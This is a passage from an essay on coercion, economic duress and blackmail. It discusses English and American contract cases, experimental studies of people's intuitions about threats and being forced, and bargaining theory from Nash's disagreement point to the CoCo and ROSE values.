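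The other circumstance is manoeuvring someone who has a legal claim into a position where she has to give it up. Lord Hodge found two examples:

- In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the liquidators of a collapsed company needed shareholders to approve a plan that would fund their work. The company's former chairman, James Ting, used forgery and false evidence to oppose it. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators promised not to pursue him, and he let the plan through.
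- In a 2012 case about a ship called the *Cenk Kaptanoglu*, the owners had promised to carry a cargo of scrap metal to China, then hired the ship out to someone else. They assured the customers that they would find a substitute and pay full compensation, so the customers didn't look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners said they would provide the substitute only if the customers gave up their claims.

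Conscience works fairly well as a baseline in these two cases. We compare the victim's position with what it would have been if the other side had behaved honestly. The judges in *Borrelli* wrote that by dropping his opposition, Ting "did no more than he should have done from the outset." The liquidators' baseline was therefore the position they would have been in if nobody had dishonestly obstructed the plan, and refusing his terms would have left them much worse off than that.

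The prosecution cases fit less neatly. The father had no right to have his son escape trial, and a bank that reports a forger isn't behaving badly. The bank seems to have acted wrongly by using the state's power to punish the son as a way to make the father pay a debt that wasn't his. That resembles James Lindgren's account of blackmail, in which the blackmailer bargains with somebody else's leverage. This explains the courts' disapproval of the bank better than it explains what the father lost.

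Lord Hodge thought the airline's conduct was "hard-nosed" but not reprehensible. It had used its monopoly power openly and within its contract, whereas Ting and the shipowners had misled people. English judges have no general power to correct unequal bargaining positions, and English law has no general rule that people must negotiate in good faith. Judges leave the regulation of monopolies to Parliament, so a sole supplier may charge what it likes, as the village baker could when he raised his prices.

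### Lord Burrows and bad-faith demands

Lord Burrows preferred a narrower rule for demands that someone give up a claim. Under his rule, such a demand is illegitimate if the party making it deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to the demand, has no defence to the claim, and does not genuinely believe that it has one.

The airline had made its agent more vulnerable by cutting the agent's supply of tickets. But it honestly thought that it didn't owe most of the commission, and the agent hadn't proved that the airline was acting in bad faith about the rest. Lord Burrows therefore agreed that the agent should lose. If the airline had known that it owed the money, he would have decided for the agent, but Lord Hodge would not.

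They also disagreed about *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). Gallaher, the only distributor of certain popular cigarettes, delivered a consignment to the wrong one of CTN's warehouses, where thieves took it. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN had to bear the loss. It demanded the £17,000 price and said that otherwise it would stop giving CTN credit. CTN paid, sued to recover the money and lost, largely because Gallaher had made the demand in good faith. (By the time of the appeal Gallaher knew of its mistake, but it still hadn't repaid the money.)

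The table shows how each judge would decide these cases:

| Case | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| Ting and the liquidators | Duress | Duress |
| Shipowners and their customers | Duress | Duress, assuming that the owners knew they had no defence |
| Airline, honestly mistaken | No duress | No duress |
| Airline, if it had known that it owed the money | No duress | Duress |
| Gallaher, honestly mistaken | No duress | No duress |
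| Gallaher, if it had known that CTN owed nothing | No duress | Duress |

Lord Burrows keeps the baseline of existing legal rights but applies it to the demand. The agent already had a claim for £1.2 million, and the airline was using its control over something else to take that claim away. His requirement of bad faith protects people who make honest mistakes about those rights. It is unrelated to the victim's position, since an agent loses just as much whether the airline is mistaken or lying.

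Lord Hodge objected that the airline could have charged its agent a large fee for a new contract without anyone calling it duress, and asked why demanding a waiver should be different. Lord Burrows answered that when an agent negotiates over a fee, it has no existing right that the airline could be dishonest about. This seems right as far as it goes, but the distinction may not matter much to the agent. An airline that knew it owed £1.2 million could pay the debt and then demand £1.2 million for renewing the agency, which apparently would not be duress under Lord Burrows's rule.

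Lord Hodge's practical objection is also serious. Companies often settle disputes without knowing who is right, on legal advice that they have only some chance of winning. It would be hard to prove that a company did not believe in its own case. Lord Burrows replied that judges are used to such questions, and that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence they will want before accepting that anyone held it.

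Lord Burrows complained that nobody can predict what judges will find "reprehensible." Singapore's Court of Appeal had rejected a general doctrine of unconscionability for a similar reason. Lord Hodge said he wasn't proposing such a doctrine, because judges would have to work from the kinds of case that earlier courts had recognised. That makes his rule more predictable, but mainly because almost nobody can use it. He counted only five successful claims since 1866.

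### Market terms

The justices could have compared the deal with what people in the same trade normally agree to. Hugh Beale, editor of a leading contract law textbook, had suggested that a lawful threat might be illegitimate if the demand goes well beyond "what is normal or legitimate in commercial arrangements." Lord Burrows rejected this test as too uncertain.

A New Zealand case he discussed, *Dold v Murphy* (2020), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Three men owned a tourism company and received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars for it. Murphy owned 6.2 per cent, and the other two owned 46.9 per cent each. Murphy refused to sell unless each of the others paid him an extra 2 million.

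In a sale on ordinary terms, Murphy would have received about 6.9 million and each of the others about 52.5 million. With the extra payments, he received about 10.9 million and they kept about 50.5 million each. If the baseline is a sale in which everyone is paid in proportion to their shares, Murphy was making a threat, because his refusal would have left the others with no sale. If the baseline is the parties' legal rights, he was making an offer, since he didn't have to sell. The New Zealand Court of Appeal let him keep the money, saying that he could act in his own interest even if he was "unexpected and ungenerous".

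Lord Burrows added that Dold had a reasonable alternative, which was not to sell. He would have missed an excellent price, but he would still have owned nearly half of a company he had been content to own before the offer. Times Travel, by contrast, faced losing its business.

### Russia's loan to Ukraine

In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the UK Supreme Court had to decide what counts as illegitimate pressure between states. Russia lent Ukraine $3 billion in 2013 by buying bonds governed by English law. Ukraine didn't repay when the bonds fell due in December 2015, and the trustee sued on Russia's behalf. Ukraine argued that Russia had pressured it into borrowing in order to keep it from signing an association agreement with the European Union. It said that Russia had restricted trade and had threatened further restrictions and the use of force.

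The majority held that the trade measures could not be duress on their own, because states often use embargoes and sanctions against each other. But threats of force against Ukraine would almost inevitably involve violence against its soldiers and civilians, and probably damage to property. Those are the oldest kinds of duress in English law, and it made no difference that a state was making the threats. The court therefore refused to order Ukraine to pay without a trial.

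Ukraine is also in a stronger position on proof than Times Travel was. If it establishes that Russia made the threats, the trustee has to prove that they did not contribute to the decision to borrow. The trade measures can still matter here, because they strengthen Ukraine's case if they made the threats of force more frightening.

The majority's baseline was what English law requires of anyone, and English law forbids threats of violence but doesn't require anyone to keep trade open. Ukraine said that the trade measures also broke international law. The majority thought this irrelevant, but Lord Carnwath, dissenting on this point, didn't see why judges should ignore the rules that govern how states treat each other. If those rules set the baseline and Russia had promised by treaty to keep trade open, then threatening to close it would be threatening to put Ukraine below the baseline, much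 as a supplier does to a manufacturer by threatening to break a contract. Lord Carnwath would also have let Ukraine rely on all the pressure together, because he saw it as a single course of action.

Even if Ukraine won, rescission would normally require both sides to return what they received, which for Ukraine was $3 billion.

The company RMH Asset borrowed money towards the purchase of a German steelworks, then argued in a 2026 case that the lender had procured the loan agreement by economic duress. The judge rejected the argument and upheld the lender's claim in full, according to *Circuit Commercial Court decision on economic duress* (2026), by 4 Stone Buildings, the chambers of the lender's barrister. This is only one trial decision, but it fits the judges' reluctance to undo commercial deals in both *Times Travel* judgments.

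### The American rules

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 175, a victim can escape a contract if an improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. Section 176 lists the improper threats. The first part of the list, which Lord Hodge quotes in *Times Travel*, covers:

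- threats to commit a crime or a tort, and threats that would themselves be a crime or a tort if they obtained property;
- threats of criminal prosecution;
- threats to sue, if made in bad faith;
- threats that breach the duty of good faith under a contract with the recipient.

The last of these uses existing contractual rights as its baseline, but includes among them a right to fair dealing that English law doesn't generally recognise. Lord Hodge therefore found it of little help.

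The duty of good faith is especially important when one party wants to change a contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, the parties can agree to a new price even if the seller gives nothing extra in return. But under the code's official comments, a party can't extort a change without a legitimate commercial reason. A market shift that would make the seller lose money may be such a reason.

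Suppose the supplier promised parts for £100,000, and his cost of making them has since risen to £120,000. Under the American rule, he could probably ask for £130,000 in good faith. He couldn't if his costs were unchanged and he had noticed that the manufacturer could not buy the parts elsewhere. By the strict terms of the contract, he is threatening her in both cases. The comments partly replace those terms with what a fair trader would do when the market moves. Elhauge reaches much the same results by asking whether the supplier would have stopped delivering anyway.

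The second part of section 176 covers other threats, including lawful ones. It applies only if the resulting exchange is not on fair terms, which brings in something like the market baseline that Lord Burrows rejected. The victim must also meet one of three conditions, which are closer to a test of conscience: that the threatened act would hurt her without significantly benefiting the other party, that earlier unfair dealing made the threat significantly more effective, or that the other party was using power for illegitimate ends.

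Times Travel would have had a better chance under these rules. It gave up a claim worth about £1.2 million to keep an agency that the airline could end again at a month's notice, so a judge might well find the exchange unfair. Times Travel could then argue that the airline had dealt with it unfairly by withholding the commission and cutting its ticket allocation, and that this was why it couldn't refuse the airline's terms. The airline's honest belief that it owed nothing would weaken this argument but not necessarily defeat it.

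## How people judge threats and offers in experiments

Legal theorists often defend an account of blackmail by saying that it matches most people's verdicts. Berman, Katz, Fletcher and Lindgren all argue this way, though they disagree about what those verdicts are. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels (2010) pointed out in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that none of them had offered data, and ran an experiment to find out who was right.

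### Brian's demands

The researchers recruited 129 participants, with an average age of 25, through flyers and an e-mail list and paid them $4 each. Everyone read the same eleven short stories, in which Brian tells Victor that he will do something unless Victor meets a demand. They rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). They also answered questions about the features each theory treats as decisive, such as whether Brian's main reason for carrying out the threat would be wrongful, and whether he could repeat the demand later.

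The researchers included two of the stories to catch people who were confused or not paying attention. In one, Brian knows that Victor has killed a man and wants $1,000 not to report him. In the other, Victor has damaged Brian's car, and Brian will sue unless Victor pays for the repairs. Every theory in the experiment treats the first as blackmail and the second as lawful, and the researchers excluded 35 people who disagreed with either verdict.

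The table gives the average ratings and the theories that predicted the opposite verdict. Isenbergh did not claim to describe ordinary intuitions, but the researchers worked out what his economic account would predict and included those predictions for comparison.

| Victor must | Or Brian will | Rating | Theories that got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000 | Report a killing | 2.5 | None |
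| Pay for car repairs | Sue for the cost | −2.5 | None |
| Work sober, get treatment and give to charity | Tell their employer about his drinking | −1.6 | Lindgren |
| Pay $10,000 | Reveal that his bakery uses a cheap cake mix | 1.3 | Feinberg |
| Pay $4,000 for a biographer's work so far | Publish a damaging biography | 0.2 | No clear verdict |
| Pay $500 | Hand in his cheat sheet from a police entrance exam | 1.6 | Fletcher |
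| Withdraw his application to the police | Hand in the same cheat sheet | −1.1 | Feinberg, Lindgren, Isenbergh |
| Cut down an ugly tree | Post photographs of him having sex | 2.3 | Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1,000 | Tell his anti-smoking boss about a cigar | 0.7 | Feinberg, Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1 | Report a killing | 1.5 | Katz, Fletcher |
| Pay a penalty for missed mortgage payments | Foreclose, hoping that Victor's wife will leave him | −0.5 | Berman, Katz |

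Berman's theory, on which the demand is evidence that the blackmailer would be acting wrongly, gave the right verdict in nine of the ten clear cases. Katz's and Lindgren's theories each got eight right, Feinberg's and Isenbergh's seven, and Fletcher's six. These scores are slightly inflated because they include the two screening stories, and participants who dissented on those stories had been excluded. On the other eight cases, Berman's theory got seven right and Fletcher's four.

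The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in people's ratings each theory could explain. Berman's could explain about 73 per cent, Katz's 54, Feinberg's 48, Lindgren's 25, Isenbergh's 19 and Fletcher's 6. When the researchers used each participant's own understanding of the stories instead of the intended one, Berman's theory still ranked first, but Lindgren's now ranked above Feinberg's.

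The results may fit Fletcher's theory better than the researchers concluded. His theory requires a demand big enough to give the blackmailer lasting power over the victim, so the researchers counted the $1 story against it. But in that story Brian wants the dollar as an admission of guilt that he can use against Victor later, which looks a lot like lasting power. Participants also thought that Brian could demand more later in the $500 cheat-sheet story, although the researchers had written it to rule that out. If the story is read as the participants read it, Fletcher's theory gives the right answer.

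Hardly anyone thought blackmail should be legal, and only one person refused to impose liability in any of the stories. The screening excluded 21 people who wouldn't punish Brian for demanding $1,000 over the killing, but most of them probably didn't share Rothbard's view that blackmail should be legal, because on average they still wanted to punish him over the cake mix and the photographs.

### Which baseline fits the ratings

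The experiment tested theories of blackmail, but some of its stories also bear on the choice of baseline. People generally thought that the law should neither require nor forbid telling customers about the cake mix, or telling the boss about the cigar. If the baseline is Victor's legal rights, Brian is making him an offer in both stories. Yet people wanted to punish Brian for making it. The paradox of blackmail seems to be part of how people think, and not just a concern of theorists.

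The two cheat-sheet stories are the most useful pair. If Victor refuses, Brian hands in the sheet in both, so refusing is equally bad for him. But people wanted to punish Brian for demanding $500 and not for demanding that Victor withdraw. A baseline that depends only on what Brian owes Victor can't explain this unless what he owes depends on the demand, as the shipowners' rights did in *Universe Tankships*. Berman can explain it, because participants thought that Brian would have a bad reason for handing in the sheet after asking for money, but not after asking Victor to withdraw. (Victor is also remorseful in the second story, which may have made Brian's leniency look better.)

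A predictive baseline could also explain the difference. Readers may have guessed that a man who asks for $500 would otherwise have kept quiet, while a man who wants to keep a cheat out of the police force would otherwise have reported him. Readers weren't told what Brian would have done if he couldn't make a demand, so we can't tell whether they were applying something like Elhauge's test.

The biography is the story most like the case of the photographer with a magazine waiting, since Brian was writing the book anyway. Sixteen per cent of people were unsure about it, more than for any other story, while 49 per cent wanted liability and 35 per cent didn't. But Brian also admires Victor and asks only for his costs, and either fact could have made people more sympathetic to him. A proper test of a predictive baseline would vary only what the blackmailer would otherwise have done.

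Berman's theory gave the wrong result only in the mortgage case. Participants agreed that Brian's reasons for foreclosing were bad, but 51 per cent would still impose no liability, while 40 per cent would impose it. Robinson and colleagues infer that people accept some demands as legitimate whatever the motive. Because the split is so close, I would say only that many people do.

### What this means for the statutes

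Robinson and colleagues also compared the ratings with American law. They sorted the criminal codes of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the federal government as follows:

| Kind of statute | Codes | Demands covered | Who is excused | Clear verdicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | 19 | Property or action | People whose demand is reasonably related to the wrongdoing | 10 of 10 |
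| Broad offence, narrow exception | 10 | Property or action | People claiming what they are owed | 8 of 10 |
| Narrow offence, narrow exception | 13 | Property only | People claiming what they are owed | 9 of 10 |

The other ten codes have no exceptions. Under the second kind of statute, Brian would be guilty of a crime for making Victor work sober or withdraw from the police, but participants didn't want him convicted in either case. Under the third, he would not be guilty in the photographs case, because he asked for a tree to be cut down rather than for money, yet participants rated only the $1,000 demand over the killing higher.

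The Model Penal Code's perfect score is striking, given that its drafters said they weren't trying to follow public opinion. But the score is based on ten stories, and the researchers had to work out how each kind of statute would apply. They admit some doubt about whether the code covers the threat to hand in the cheat sheet.

They also drafted an offence that would punish anyone who demands money or something else of value for not doing an act he knows would harm someone, unless he believes the demand advances "a legitimate legal or societal interest." The offence seems too broad. Their own example of lawful pressure is a salesman who will quit unless he gets a raise. He knows his leaving would cost his employer money, so he would have to rely on the exception, and it isn't obvious that his salary is a societal interest.

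### When people say that someone was forced

In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, Phillips and Knobe (2009) asked about the person who gives in to a demand, whereas participants in blackmail experiments judge what the person making the demand deserves. In three small studies, visitors to a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7.

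In the first experiment, 52 people read about a captain whose ship would sink in a storm unless he made it lighter. Half read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and half read that he threw his wife overboard. Average agreement that he "was forced" to do it was 4.6 in the cargo version and 1.9 in the wife version.

The second study, with 56 people, involved pressure from another person. A hospital's chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the rules require the doctor to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows that the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her and knows that it will kill her. He obeys reluctantly both times, but people were more willing to say that he was forced to cure her (4.9) than to kill her (2.9). In the third study, 60 people rated whether he "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the average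 was 5.5 when the drug would cure her and 2.9 when it would kill her.

Phillips and Knobe think that people treat an option as closed partly because it would be wrong to take it. Letting the ship sink to save some cargo would be absurd, so the captain seems to have no choice but to throw the cargo overboard. He ought to keep his wife on board, so that option seems open even in a storm. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe use the relevance of alternative possibilities to explain similar effects on other judgments, including those about causes. *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (Sytsma 2023) re-examines their evidence about causes.

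In both versions, the chief gives the same order under the same rules and owes the doctor the same things. The versions differ in how much harm obeying would do to the patient. The results therefore fit Wertheimer's other requirement, that the victim must be entitled to give in. They are weak evidence of how people separate threats from offers, so they give little support to a moral baseline.

Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, repeated the ship experiment online with a captain who orders a sailor to do the throwing. They recruited 120 people and excluded 11. As before, people thought the sailor was less forced to throw passengers overboard than to throw cargo. But participants asked whether the captain *forced the sailor* to throw the passengers gave higher ratings than those asked whether the sailor *was forced*. There was no such gap for the cargo.

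If the captain forced the sailor, then the sailor was forced, so the two questions should get the same answer. Young and Phillips suggest that people adjust their answers to blame whichever man the question is about. Berman's view that there are several kinds of coercion claim offers a more charitable explanation. People may interpret the question about the captain as whether he did wrong, and the question about the sailor as whether he has an excuse. The captain can have done wrong even if the sailor has no excuse for drowning people.

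### Research payments and the people who approve them

In 2010, Largent, Grady, Miller and colleagues, in *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, surveyed people involved in protecting research participants in the United States, who might be expected to use the word "coercion" more consistently because they use it at work. They received 610 completed surveys, a response rate of 44 per cent. Over half of respondents had served on an ethics board, and 36 per cent were serving on one at the time.

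Of them, 91 per cent agreed that people are coerced if someone threatens them with harm for not taking part in a study. But 65 per cent also agreed that a payment coerces people if it gets them to take part when they otherwise wouldn't, and 82 per cent agreed that it does if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative. These last two definitions compare accepting with refusing, as Steiner's measure of pressure did, so they don't need a baseline.

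The respondents then read about Mary, who has lost her job and joins an early trial of a malaria vaccine because she feels that she has "no reasonable alternative but to participate." Only 24 per cent said that she was coerced, and 17 per cent were uncertain. So at least two in five respondents must have accepted the definition but declined to apply it to Mary, whose situation was described in almost the same words. The respondents also read about two leukaemia patients who joined a paid treatment study, one to pay his bills and the other because he had no health insurance. In each case, 27 per cent said that the patient was coerced.

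Mary's case is an offer on the usual baselines, because the researchers owe her nothing and refusing leaves her where she was. Most respondents' verdicts therefore fit a baseline account better than their definitions do. Sixty-four per cent expressed their worry in other terms, saying that the payment unduly influenced Mary.

Wertheimer co-wrote the survey, and he and Largent had their own view of which answers were right. Replying to a reader's comment on their blog post about the results, they wrote that coercion always involves a threat, so offers of payment never coerce. *Misconceptions about coercion and undue influence*, which discusses the same survey, adds that coercion and undue influence are entirely different things, not two points on a scale. Millum and Garnett, who think payment can subject poor people to a researcher's will, could reply that the 82 per cent had noticed something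 real. But because of the mismatch over Mary, neither side can simply appeal to how professionals use the word "coercion".

Some boards apply the word "coercive" much more broadly. *The shell game* describes one that objected to an educational brochure about clinical trials because it considered the word "hope" coercive. *Persuasion or coercion?* (2022) reports that mental-health professionals also disagree about what counts as informal coercion of patients. Official advice on payment has become more relaxed, at least in the United States. *A taxing problem* (2024) reports that a federal advisory committee sees no concern about undue influence in most kinds of research payment.

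### From the word to the decision

If a theorist says everyone shares his intuition about a case, a survey can show he is wrong. That matters for theories like Fletcher's and Lindgren's, which rely partly on appeals to shared intuitions. It matters much less for Rothbard's, because he would legalise blackmail even if everybody disapproved of it. Surveys are also useful to people who write rules, because a board member who thinks any effective payment is coercive will apply a ban on coercion very differently from one who looks for a threat.

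Deriving a definition from these findings is harder. Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* distinguishes two explanations of why moral judgments affect answers to apparently factual questions. Morality may be part of the ordinary concept, or it may interfere with how people apply a non-moral concept. The average ratings would be the same in both cases. If morality is part of the concept of being forced, the ratings of the captain support a moralised definition. If it interferes, they reflect a common mistake, and a good definition should depart from them.

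Even a settled definition wouldn't show that the judgments behind it are justified. Westen, for example, accepts that people share the intuition behind blackmail laws but thinks they are misapplying it.

It also would not help Victor decide whether to pay. Suppose everyone agreed to call both the SALE and the COSTLY photographer blackmailers. If the subject were known never to pay, the COSTLY photographer would have no reason to approach her, since he would lose 5 by publishing. But the SALE photographer would sell the picture to the magazine for 20, and she would lose 100 when she could have paid 30, leaving her 70 worse off. She could not work out which man she was dealing with from ratings of how much either deserves punishment.

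## The disagreement point in bargaining theory

Economists would treat the subject and the photographer as two people haggling over a price. The baseline in bargaining theory is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the two sides receive if they reach no agreement. In SALE, where the photographer has a magazine waiting, he gains 20 and the subject loses 100 if she refuses, so the disagreement point is (20, −100). In COSTLY, where he would lose 5 by publishing, it is (−5, −100) if he would carry out his threat and (0, 0) if he would not.

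### The Nash product

The best-known rule for choosing an agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two sides' payoffs at the disagreement point, and u₁ and u₂ their payoffs under some agreement. Nash's rule picks the agreement that leaves neither side below its disagreement payoff and makes this product as large as possible:

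(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Because the rule measures gains from the disagreement point, moving that point can change which agreement it selects. Suppose two people jointly run a charity and must choose between two projects. One cares about suffering everywhere, and the other mostly about her own town. At first, if they fail to agree, they will carry on as they are. Then they learn that failing to agree would lead to a global disaster, which would be 10,000 units worse for the first person but only 2 units worse for the second.

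| If they fail to agree | Gains from project A | Product | Gains from project B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things carry on as now | (2, 10) | 20 | (4, 6) | 24 |
| Global disaster | (10,002, 12) | 120,024 | (10,004, 8) | 80,032 |

The rule picks B in the first case and A in the second, although neither project has changed. Proportional changes in each person's gain determine which project has the larger product. Once a disaster is possible, switching from A to B raises the first person's gain by only 0.02 per cent and cuts the second person's by a third. The person who most fears a breakdown therefore has less influence over the agreement.

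If failing to agree instead meant that each of them got half the budget to spend as they liked, there might be no compromise that both preferred.

When the two sides can pay each other and value money equally, the rule is simpler. Two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the sides split the gain evenly. If T is the most they can have between them, the first side gets:

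u₁ = d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = T/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

In SALE, the best joint outcome is that he doesn't publish, so T is 0. He gets (20 + 100)/2, so she pays him 60.

The formula depends on the difference between d₁ and d₂. A bargainer therefore gains as much by making a breakdown £1 worse for the other side as by making it £1 better for himself.

### Choosing a threat before bargaining

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which the sides can make threats. In his model, each side first commits itself to what it will do if talks fail, and then they bargain with those threats as the disagreement point. They normally reach an agreement, so neither side carries out its threat, but the threats still determine the terms. If the COSTLY photographer can commit himself to publishing, the disagreement point is (−5, −100) and he gets 47.50. If he can't, it is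 (0, 0) and he gets nothing.

Other economists proposed solutions for bargaining with threats. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, showed that the major solutions all give the same answer when two players can transfer money. They call their version the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, and find it by splitting a game into one part where the players' interests are opposed and another where they are identical.

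*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives an example. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The competitive part of each cell is half the difference between the two payoffs, and the cooperative part is their average. The bottom-left cell, for instance, splits into (260, −260) and (340, 340). In the competitive game, the row player chooses the bottom row and the column player limits the loss by choosing the right-hand column, which gives (100, −100). In the cooperative game, both want the bottom-left cell, worth 340 to each. Adding the two results gives the CoCo value, (440, 240). The players can reach it if they play bottom left and the row player then pays the column player 160.

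Splitting the gain evenly from a disagreement point of (300, 100) gives the same result. The two sides have 400 between them at that point and could have 680, so each gains 140. Neither has to do anything spiteful in this game, because they would also end up at (300, 100) if each looked after itself.

The case is different when one side can hurt the other. In an example from Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, one player gains a button that costs him nothing to press and that the other player would pay $1,000 to keep him from pressing. The competitive part of pressing it is (500, −500), and the cooperative part of leaving it alone is (0, 0). The CoCo value is therefore (500, −500), so the other player pays him $500 not to press it. If the button did $10,000 of damage, he would get $5,000. Diffractor objects that players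 who share out gains this way have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

### Threats that might not be carried out

These results assume that the threats are binding. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off game. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled a version of the game without commitment. They got different results and could recover the original ones only by adding assumptions.

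Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had looked at the same difficulty from the victim's side in a lecture of March 1959. In Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of the lecture, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish the victim or accept the result. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, illustrates the model with these losses to the victim:

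| | Victim resists | Victim complies |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener accepts | 0 | 20 |
| Threatener punishes | 100 | 20 |

If p is the probability of punishment, the victim loses 100p on average by resisting and 20 by complying. The victim should comply if p is above 20 per cent, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk. The photographer's subject can pay 30 to avoid losing 100, so her critical risk is 30 per cent.

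The threatener has to convince the victim that p is above this level. Apart from the kind of advance commitment Schelling described, Ellsberg suggests making the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, seeming irrational, or, like Hitler, being irrational.

His example was a "little old lady" who passed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would splash it on him. She had little to gain from splashing him, but the teller gave her $3,420. According to InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), when police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. The teller's decision was still reasonable, because the money wasn't his and he lost very little by complying. If we change the 20 in the table to 1, the critical risk falls to 1 per cent. Banks responded by installing locks and alarms that staff couldn't override.

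Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested threats that nobody is bound to carry out. In their online experiment, players A and B had a minute to agree how to divide 100 tokens, and each received a known payoff if they failed. In some sessions, B could respond to a failure by reducing A's payoff to zero, which also cut B's to 9.

Suppose A normally gets 60 tokens and B gets 30 if they fail to agree. An even split of the gain from agreement would then give B 35. If B could commit to the nuclear option, the disagreement point would be (0, 9), and B would get 54.5. But B couldn't commit, and the players met only once. If B cared only about tokens, B would never use the option, so having it should not affect the bargain.

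Heinicke and colleagues therefore modelled players who sometimes act on impulse and who care about both their own payoff and their share of the total. They call the concern for share "spite" and measure it from 0 (only the player's own payoff matters) to 1 (only the share matters). Under their formula, B would prefer the nuclear option to the ordinary payoffs of (60, 30) if B's spite is above about 0.52. The threshold rises to about 0.82 if the ordinary payoffs are (30, 60), because B then has more to lose and A has less to lose. The results broadly fit these predictions, since B was more likely to use the option when A's ordinary payoff was high or B's was low.

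Only 15 per cent of B players ever used the option, and fewer than 3 per cent of negotiations ended that way. But A players earned considerably less than in sessions without it, and B players did no better overall. With the option available, pairs were more likely to agree even when their ordinary disagreement payoffs totalled more than 100 and they would have been better off walking away. Pairs achieved 84 per cent of the possible gain in efficiency without the option and 57 per cent with it.

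The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people split gains evenly from the disagreement point. In ordinary sessions with disagreement payoffs of 60 and 30, the weaker player got nearly all of the ten-token gain, ending with almost 40 tokens instead of the 35 that an even split would give. Heinicke and colleagues suggest that people moved towards an equal division of the whole 100 because they disliked inequality.

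### The axiom behind the $500

The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms, so anyone who objects to paying $500 for the button has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that having more actions available can't leave a player worse off. The argument for paying the $500 relies on it as follows:

1. Suppose the owner has no choice but to press the button, and the other player can prevent this only by choosing an outcome in which she pays him $500. She would rather lose $500 than $1,000, so she pays.
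2. Now give the owner the option of leaving the button alone. By the axiom, he must still get at least $500.
3. Her special way of choosing that outcome is now redundant, because the players could produce it themselves. By another axiom, removing it changes nothing, so he still gets at least $500.

The second step is hard to accept. She might pay $500 to stop a disaster that nobody could otherwise prevent, but that is no reason to pay a man who can choose not to press the button.

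Diffractor also gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If a driver's car has never had a steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. Having a steering wheel makes him worse off, because the other driver can then demand that he swerve some of the time.

### A fallback that each side would choose for itself

Diffractor's first repair changes the disagreement point to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's fallback is its best response to the other's if talks fail. The sides then split the gain evenly, as before. (Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the players can also coordinate using a shared random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights.) *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* describes a similar earlier approach, in which the players' uncooperative play of the game supplies the threats.

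This gives sensible results for the photographers. The one with a magazine waiting would publish if talks failed, so he still gets 60. The one who would lose money by publishing would not publish, so he gets nothing. The repair works much like a predictive baseline, since it depends on what each side would do if it had nothing to gain by frightening the other.

It is less successful with the button. Pressing it costs the owner nothing, so pressing it and leaving it alone are both equilibria. He would get nothing if pressing it cost him a cent, but about $500 if he got a cent's worth of enjoyment from pressing it. Diffractor acknowledges the general problem that a game can have many equilibria and the theory doesn't determine which to use.

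Games with more than two players are even harder, because what a group can achieve depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives axioms for a value that covers such games, but that value depends partly on the players' ability to threaten one another, which Diffractor is trying to exclude.

A commenter on the post questions the repair itself. Diffractor says that a player chooses a harmful fallback only because he expects the other to give in. The commenter replies that this is a perfectly good reason for agents who choose whole policies in advance. A driver in Chicken can adopt the policy of going straight, so the car without a steering wheel isn't such a strange comparison. The commenter also worries that players would try to change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better equilibrium, for example by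 learning to enjoy pressing the button.

The same commenter suggests using what actually happens when talks break down, but points out that we can't observe this when people reach an agreement. We could look at similar talks that failed, but then a player could improve his position by carrying out a few threats, just as a gang could if we judged it by its record of breaking windows.

### The ROSE value and the honest baker

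*Unifying Bargaining*, the series that includes Diffractor's post, goes on to propose the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is meant to ensure that giving players the power to destroy each other's payoffs, at no loss to themselves, doesn't change what anyone gets.

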